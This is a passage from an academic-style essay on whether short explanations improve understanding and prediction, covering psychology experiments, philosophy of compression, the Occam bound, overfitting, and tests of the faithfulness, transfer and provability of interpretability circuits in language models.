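Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an unfamiliar event, such as why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

| Explanation of C | Average rating, 51 participants | Average rating, 50 new participants |
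|---|---|---|
| A causes C | 2.71 | Not included |
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |

People did not rate the shortest explanation as the most complete. Adding a step between the cause and the effect raised the rating considerably, while adding a separate cause or a separate effect made no reliable difference. Three of the four explanations contain the same number of causal claims, so counting claims could not predict these ratings, which depended on whether the claims formed a chain.

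Korman and Khemlani's explanation is that people can imagine a causal chain as one sequence of events, but have to imagine two separate causes as two sequences. "A causes C" is also a single sequence, so their theory predicted that people would find it complete, but people did not.

Korman and Khemlani report that in a study by Zemla and colleagues, people thought less of an explanation the more incomplete it seemed, with a correlation of −0.65. This suggests that readers will prefer an account of how one component of a network passes information to the next over a shorter list of important components.

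But Zindos don't exist, so the participants learned nothing true about them. An explanation can clearly feel complete without giving any understanding. The feeling is also unstable. In a 1986 study by Miyake, which Korman and Khemlani cite, people asked to explain how a sewing machine works went back and forth between feeling that they understood it and feeling that they needed to know more. Confidence in a model is no more reliable as a guide to understanding. In the first apartment experiment, people with the short visible formula were slightly more confident in the model than people with the long hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to how closely they followed it. In the second experiment, there was no difference in confidence.

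The experiments so far support the fourth premise mainly for prediction. They tested linear formulas, short rules, trees and causal stories, mostly on people with no special training. The reader of a circuit is usually a researcher who can spend a day on it, so differences in response time may matter much less and missing steps may matter more.

### Understanding as compression

Some philosophers see a closer connection between brevity and understanding. In 1974, Michael Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several laws that would otherwise be unrelated. In 1981, Philip Kitcher argued that explanations unify our knowledge by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. On both views, an explanation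 is better when it accounts for more with fewer assumptions or patterns of argument, so one that is short because it covers less has no advantage.

Wilkenfeld (2018), in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that understanding consists in compression. On this account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. The definition has two parts, a stored representation and a process for getting information out of it.

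Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a logical system for an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician instead remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy, and can rebuild the rest. A logician who forgot how that kind of proof works would get stuck too, so remembering just the rules and strategy is useful only to someone with the skills to fill in the steps.

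This makes the length of an explanation a poor measure of how well people will understand it. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she understands why. His spouse, who knows from experience how such meetings overrun, understands it better from the same sentence. Similarly, the nine-edge circuit for closing strings is a short explanation only for someone who already knows what an attention head does.

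One objection is that people can compress information in ways that don't help them understand it. For example, someone could memorise a proof more easily by noticing that certain symbols tend to repeat. Wilkenfeld replies that people seldom store proofs like that, and that the kinds of compression people find useful generally do improve understanding. This may be true, but it weakens the thesis. If only compression that people can use counts, we need to know what makes it usable, and we can't learn that by counting bits.

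### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use an example from astronomy to argue that compressing data doesn't always improve understanding. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced these records to three laws that improved people's understanding of the planets. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating common terms, but this wouldn't have helped anyone understand the planets better.

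The example is a problem for Wilkenfeld because the stenographer can reproduce everything in Brahe's catalogue from a shorter description, which seems to be enough for better understanding on Wilkenfeld's account. Wilkenfeld could reply that the useful information is where the planets will be next year. But neither the catalogue nor the shorthand supplies that, so prediction distinguishes Kepler from the stenographer, and Kepler's shorter description follows from it.

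That is roughly what Queloz and Beckmann conclude. For them, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes it possible to predict new cases. Whatever we can predict we don't have to store, so understanding leads to compression without being the same thing. They state this in terms of description length. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

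where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unpredicted. Suppose someone reports each day which of its 24 hours were rainy. Without a model, this takes 24 bits. If rain always comes in a single six-hour band within the day, the report only has to give the starting hour. There are 19 possibilities, so five bits are enough. The reporter saves the other 19 by knowing something about the weather.

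The stenographer also found a pattern, but it was in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann say the same about ordinary file compression, which exploits repeated strings and requires no understanding of what the text is about. It therefore matters which structure a compressed description exploits. An extracted rule list can be like the shorthand if it captures only the network's answers and not how the network computes them.

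In 1993, Paul Humphreys gave a counterexample to the idea that more unification always means more understanding. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives using only the Sheffer stroke, where A↑B means that A and B are not both true. But this makes formulas longer. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" becomes (A↑B)↑((A↑A)↑(B↑B)). For everyday reasoning, the smaller vocabulary isn't worth the longer formulas, although we do learn something about logic from the fact that a single connective is enough.

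### Whether understanding is compact for social reasons

Limited memory explains why people can't use enormous models, but it doesn't explain why they admire a theory that fits on one page. Queloz and Beckmann think that the reason is social:

1. People rely on one another's abilities, so they need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from.
2. It is hard to observe directly whether someone would cope with unfamiliar cases, because their record mostly consists of routine ones.
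3. People therefore look for signs of understanding, for example by asking for an explanation or posing a what-if question.
4. Someone who can state a few general principles can show their understanding quickly.
5. A few general principles are also easier to teach.
6. Human understanding is therefore under pressure to become more compact than individual memory alone requires.

A weight λ on the length of a model can represent the pressure to keep it short. People then look for the model with the lowest value of L(D|M) + λL(M), where L(M) is the model's length and L(D|M) is the amount of information it leaves unpredicted. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and leaves 500 unpredicted, and another takes 300 bits and leaves 250. With λ = 1, the longer model is better, with a total of 550 against 600. With λ = 2, the shorter one is better, with 700 against 850. Someone who has to teach the subject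 may therefore reasonably prefer a shorter model that predicts less well.

The steps are plausible, but Queloz and Beckmann offer no experiments, and existing experiments only partly support their argument. If compact explanations earn trust, people should rely more on a model with a short visible formula, and raters should find short rules more convincing, but studies found neither effect. These results aren't decisive, because people may judge a formula differently from how they judge a person explaining something, and even the longer rules had only a handful of conditions, few enough to say in one breath. Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with fewer causes fits the argument better, but that preference could equally come from reasoning habits unrelated to other people.

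Biologists have to teach students and convince colleagues just as physicists do, but their theories are much less compact. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, attribute this to living things themselves, which have a huge number of parts at many scales, behave differently when conditions change, and have properties that are hard to predict from their parts. The need to teach and convince evidently cannot produce simple laws if the subject doesn't have them. Kepler's laws are compact partly because planets move in a simple way.

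Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, since they claim only that social pressure is one influence among several. They regard skills that people can't put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position, as compressed but under less pressure to become a set of principles. But the other influences, including limited memory and the danger of fitting a model too closely to past data, push in the same direction as social pressure. An experimenter could separate them by having two groups learn the same system, one for their own use and the other to teach it to someone else, and comparing their explanations. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, the future teachers should end up with fewer principles, even if both groups predict the system equally well.

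Queloz and Beckmann's account also gives a reason not to expect compactness inside a neural network. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to explain itself or teach anyone, so they expect it to develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate.

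## Whether smaller explanations predict better

The last of the five premises is that smaller explanations predict new cases better. A network with opaque understanding already casts some doubt on this. The new cases can be cases in the world, such as new patients, or new outputs of the network. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied predictions about the world for decades, but tests of predictions about networks are recent.

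### A guarantee for short hypotheses

In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a result now known as the Occam bound. Suppose that a hypothesis takes b bits to write down and gets N examples right, and that the examples come independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis of 100 bits has an error rate of at most 0.7%. For a hypothesis of 5,000 bits, the limit is about 35%. The proof has three steps:

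1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis gets all N examples right is less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).
2. There are at most 2^b hypotheses of b bits, so the chance that any bad one among them gets all the examples right is at most 2^b × e^(−εN).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

The proof uses the number of hypotheses, not their content. Suppose a researcher lists 2¹⁰⁰ enormous neural networks before seeing any data. Picking one takes 100 bits, so a network from the list that fits the examples gets the same 0.7% guarantee as a short rule. Even a very simple rule gets no guarantee if it isn't on the list.

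However, the researcher must choose the code before she sees the examples. Otherwise she could give the best-fitting network a one-bit name, and the formula would give an error bound below 0.04%. That bound would be invalid, because the second step would have to count every network she might have named. A short description is therefore valuable only under a code fixed in advance.

The bound also requires new examples to come from the same source as the old ones. Speakers of Goodman's language can apply it to "all emeralds are grue" as validly as English speakers can apply it to "all emeralds are green". Both guarantees hold only for emeralds examined before 2050, so they don't cover the emeralds on which the two hypotheses disagree.

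### Overfitting

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used the Akaike criterion to explain why simple theories often predict well. A curve fitted to data follows accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Hirotugu Akaike had shown that, under fairly general conditions, the log-likelihood of the best fit therefore overestimates its log-likelihood on new data, on average by about one unit for each adjustable parameter. The criterion subtracts one unit per parameter to correct for this. A parabola has one more parameter than a straight line, so it should predict better than the line if it raises the log-likelihood by 3, but worse if it raises it by only 0.6.

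Simplicity has no value of its own in this argument. Dubova and colleagues likewise describe parsimony as a by-product of such criteria, whose main aim is arguably predictive accuracy.

In 1999, Pedro Domingos separated two versions of Ockham's razor. He accepted that a simpler model is preferable if it predicts equally well, since people find it easier to use. But he rejected the claim that, of two models that fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably predict better. Methods that combine many decision trees, for example, often predict better than one small tree. He blamed overfitting on the number of models researchers try, rather than the complexity of the one they choose. If someone tests a million tiny rules that guess at random on ten yes-or-no examples, about 977 will get every example right.

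Very large models can also predict well, even when mid-sized ones don't. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this pattern, called *double descent*, with data from a cubic curve plus noise. A cubic formula predicts new points well and a polynomial of degree 20 predicts them badly, but a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts them well again. When a formula has more parameters than there are data points, many versions of it pass through every point, and common fitting procedures tend to select a smooth one. That version is simple in a way that the number of parameters doesn't measure. Dubova and colleagues add that it is unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

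### Networks that compress well

The Occam bound is useless for a network if we describe the network by listing its raw weights. A million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits, so with 50,000 training images the bound on the error rate is over 40,000%. To bring it below 100%, we would have to describe the network in fewer than about 72,000 bits, or nine kilobytes.

Researchers have compressed models on roughly this scale. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained image classifiers whose weights could change only along a limited number of random directions, then rounded the coordinates. For a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate of at most about 58%, compared with 90% for guessing. In 2024, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token for a language model the size of GPT-2 small, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly.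 Later that year, they extended such guarantees to a model with 70 billion parameters by counting individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as data points.

These guarantees are loose, since real networks make far fewer errors than the guarantees allow. But they support a connection between compression and prediction much more than one between readability and prediction, because a list of rounded coordinates along random directions means nothing to a reader.

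### Whether a simple accurate model exists

Finding a small model that predicts well can take a lot of computation, so it would help to know beforehand whether one is likely to exist. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr studied this question in 2022. Their *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and the *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class in this set. If the ratio is large, the set may well contain a simple model. Suppose 1% of a complex class is accurate and 500 simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that none of the 500 is accurate is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

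Simple models are not really a random sample, so this argument makes a simple accurate model plausible rather than certain. Semenova and colleagues also suggest that if several very different learning methods reach similar accuracy on a dataset, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

A short rule list that predicts loan defaults as well as a network does could replace the network without explaining it, since the network might implement a different member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well.

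### Predictions under changed conditions

A simple model can also have an advantage when conditions change. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, ask when a linear formula predicts better than a flexible model in a new environment, such as another hospital. In their simplest case, the best prediction in each hospital is a shared linear formula plus a nonlinear correction. The correction is g_s in the source hospital, where the models learn, and g_t in the target hospital. A perfectly trained flexible model takes g_s with it to the target hospital, while the linear model has no correction. The linear model then has the smaller mean squared error if

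⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖² < 1/2

Here ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two corrections over patients, and ‖g_s‖² is the average square of the first.

For example, suppose the correction has the same shape in the target hospital but only 40% of the strength. Apart from unavoidable noise, the linear model's error is 0.4² = 0.16 times ‖g_s‖² and the flexible model's is 0.6² = 0.36 times ‖g_s‖², so the linear model is better. If the correction keeps 70% of its strength, the errors are 0.49 and 0.09 times ‖g_s‖², so the flexible model is better.

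Flexible models also often have more estimation error when data are limited, which favours the linear model. Under further simplifying assumptions, an extra estimation error of 0.2‖g_s‖² raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Imperfect measurements can also weaken complex patterns more than linear ones. If a patient's true state and the measured value are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a linear pattern keeps half its strength in the measurements and a purely cubic one keeps an eighth.

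But the linear model has an advantage only if the unstable part of the relationship is nonlinear. If the linear part changes as well, both models will make errors at the new hospital because of it, and if the nonlinear part is stable, leaving it out makes predictions worse. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on whole hospitals or periods not used in training, because testing on a random sample of patients from the original hospital can't show which patterns are stable.

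Dubova and colleagues hold that simplifying assumptions help when they are true. There is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few important variables. But aspirin has many known effects on the body, so a model that assumes it has no side effects may predict worse than one that allows for several.

### Testing circuits on new inputs

The Occam bound also applies to circuits, which are hypotheses about a model's output. The prompts used to find a circuit are the examples. Specifying which 13 of 2,041 edges are in the circuit takes about 110 bits. If that circuit matches the model's answer on all 1,000 prompts in the search, then with 95% confidence it will disagree with the model on at most 7.9% of similar prompts. For 26 edges, the limit is 14%. The 1,158-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small takes about 7,200 bits to describe,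 so the bound guarantees nothing unless the search used more than about 5,000 prompts.

But a researcher can run the finished circuit on new prompts. If it matches the model on 1,000 of them, the limit on its error rate falls to 0.3%, however many edges the circuit has. Size no longer matters because the researcher is testing a single hypothesis instead of choosing among many. A small circuit is therefore reassuring mainly when new tests are impossible, and language models are usually easy to test on new prompts.

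Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested published circuits on 100 new prompts each, using borrowed activations. The name-completion circuit, which has 963 edges in their version, gave the model's answer 99% of the time. The docstring circuit, which has 24 edges, matched the model 34% of the time. Docstring circuits of the same size found by four search methods averaged between 28% and 37%, so 24 edges may be too few for this task. A 235-edge circuit for the war task named a possible end year 99.7% of the time.

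### Worst cases

A circuit can choose the same answer as the model but give it a very different probability. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full output probabilities of circuit and model on these three tasks, using a million pairs of prompts per task. In each pair, the circuit ran on one prompt with activations taken from the other. The paper measured the difference by *KL divergence*, which is zero if the circuit and the model give identical probabilities and large if the circuit gives a very low probability to an output that is likely under the model.

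| Task | Average, any pair of prompts | Largest, any pair | Average, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| War | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

In the worst case for name completion, the input was a sentence in which Tiffany and Sean went to a house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the model uses additional components in romantic contexts. The other four involved a basketball, so those ten cases alone are weak evidence for that explanation.

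Some of the divergence comes from the replacement activations. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases took theirs from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" too. The circuits did much better on the matched pairs, where the second prompt shared details such as the place and object with the first, as in the original studies. However, the worst cases for name completion and docstrings were still about 15 and 10 standard deviations above the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder test by arguing that the place and object have no role in the published account of the name-completion circuit. That seems fair, because an explanation under which a detail is irrelevant should still work when the detail changes.

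The war circuit was the most reliable of the three. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its output differed most from the model's when the war began in a year such as 1694, which leaves few possible end years in the century, and the other prompt allowed nearly all of them. The most reliable circuit is also far from minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges with little effect.

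### Unstable scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that even an average score depends on many small choices. The name-completion circuit originally scored 87%. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads, still distinguishing between word positions, its median score was well above 100%.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the data, some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matched the model much better on average than on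 many individual prompts.

Which circuit is smallest can depend on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny compiled transformer that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge if researchers replace its activations with zeros, but not if they replace them with activations from another input, because those carry the same information. So before looking for the smallest circuit, researchers have to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

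*CircuitKIT* (2026) gives a more extreme example from GPT-2 small, where one circuit scored a perfect 1.000 on a patching test but 0.217 when everything outside it was set to zero.

A score above 100% is good if the aim is to do the task but bad if the aim is to predict the model. *MIB* therefore supplements the area under the faithfulness curve with a second measure,

∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share k of the model's edges. By this measure, a circuit at 130% is as far from the model as one at 70%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests using it when the aim is to explain the model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

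### Variety of inputs and circuit size

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Each circuit kept 5% of a model's edges. They compared 136 pairs of versions that differed in wording, length or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit did about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

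One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while a circuit found on questions about the eighth scored 0.93. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding two numbers scored 0.90 on sums of three numbers, the same as the circuit found on those sums.

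Circuits of the same size scored very differently depending on the variety of examples used to find them. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on repeated sequences scored −0.47 on name completion, which is worse than no circuit at all. A circuit of equal size found on an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each, at least as high as the circuits found on a single task scored on their own tasks (0.63 and 0.60). The mixed-task circuit evidently combined two mechanisms, since 98% of its edges were in at least one of the single-task circuits.

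Rai and colleagues also varied circuit size from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Small circuits often transferred unevenly. In name completion, their scores fell sharply on some new versions of the task but held up or rose on others. They found no size below which circuits generally stopped working on new versions.

High faithfulness can require a large circuit even on one version of a task. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a network with the same 32,491-edge graph as GPT-2 small needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on name completion and 16,000, about half the graph, to reach 95%. A comparable network with adversarial training needed 1,000 and 2,000 edges to reach the same thresholds. The smallest circuit that passes a 90% threshold may therefore leave out many small contributions, and a researcher can't assume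 that these are irrelevant to new inputs.

### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Even a careful search can choose the wrong circuit if its score doesn't reliably predict performance on new prompts. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same search method. They checked whether the better-scoring circuit, whose probabilities were closer to the model's on one set of prompts, also gave the model's answer more often on another set. In four tasks, the better-scoring circuit gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

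With borrowed activations, the circuit with the better score was worse by only about one or two percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in a hundred, so chance may explain some of these reversals. Mistakes were more serious when zeros replaced the missing signals. The circuit with the better score was worse in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one search method the average loss was nearly 12 points.

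To find out why, they selected 100 pairs in which the mistake persisted on new prompts. They then replaced some of the substitute signals with the model's real ones, without changing either circuit. This reversed the choice in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, but counted a set only if it also worked on prompts not used in the search. A high score can therefore partly reflect how well a circuit tolerates artificial inputs, and trimming a circuit to the smallest size that still scores highly may favour that tolerance.

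### Turning an explanation into a proof

No random sample can rule out rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that putting a close upper limit on the 95th percentile of a circuit's divergence with 95% confidence takes 1,282 random cases. Doing the same for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236, and the worst case could still be much worse than that percentile.

A proof can cover every input. Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits come with proofs that cover small changes to given images. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. It judges the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this method because it tests an explanation's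 accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. In their explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so it attends mostly to the largest number and then copies what it attends to.

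A proof consists of a general argument and a computation on the model's weights. The computation is by far the longer part, so proof length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities the explanation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
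| Avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The first proof needs no explanation of how the model works, because it checks all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. The second uses the structure of the attention head. If the model is right about simpler sequences such as 12, 12, 40, 30 and 7, 7, 40, 30, it must also be right about 12, 7, 40, 30. This makes the second proof about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

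The third proof also uses the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. It can therefore treat many small numbers together by assuming the worst case for them. This proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but the guarantee falls by another 25 points.

A better explanation makes a shorter proof possible, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. The quality of the explanation also matters among proofs of the same length. Proofs that approximate the head's attention by a single pattern gave better guarantees for models whose attention was closer to one pattern.

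A weak guarantee doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad. Without one mathematical trick for adding up error limits, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%, although the explanation and the number of operations are about the same. A proof also has to allow for small effects that the explanation leaves out. Removing the effect of word order on attention hardly changes the models' accuracy, but a proof must still rule out that such effects combine in the worst way. If ten errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 3 in size, but without knowing the signs we can only guarantee that it is at most 10. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of unexplained errors a major obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't add up.

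### Proofs for larger models

Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the error in each layer and how much later layers can amplify it. If each layer can at most double an error, for example, the bound grows about a thousandfold over ten layers.

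This gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several latents affect the same neuron. Penalizing these interactions made the crosscoder much easier to approximate. Keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron then preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also describes an earlier study of networks trained on group operations from abstract algebra, in which a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

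Another approach is to change the model to make a proof possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed the normalisation layers from a transformer the size of GPT-2 and replaced the remaining attention heads with short programs. Somani then used an automatic solver to check a three-edge quotation-mark circuit on 1,280 prompts. The solver confirmed that the circuit behaved as claimed on every prompt, that each edge was necessary on some of them, and that small changes to the final activations would not alter the answers. These results hold only for the chosen prompts and, as Somani acknowledges, only for the altered model.
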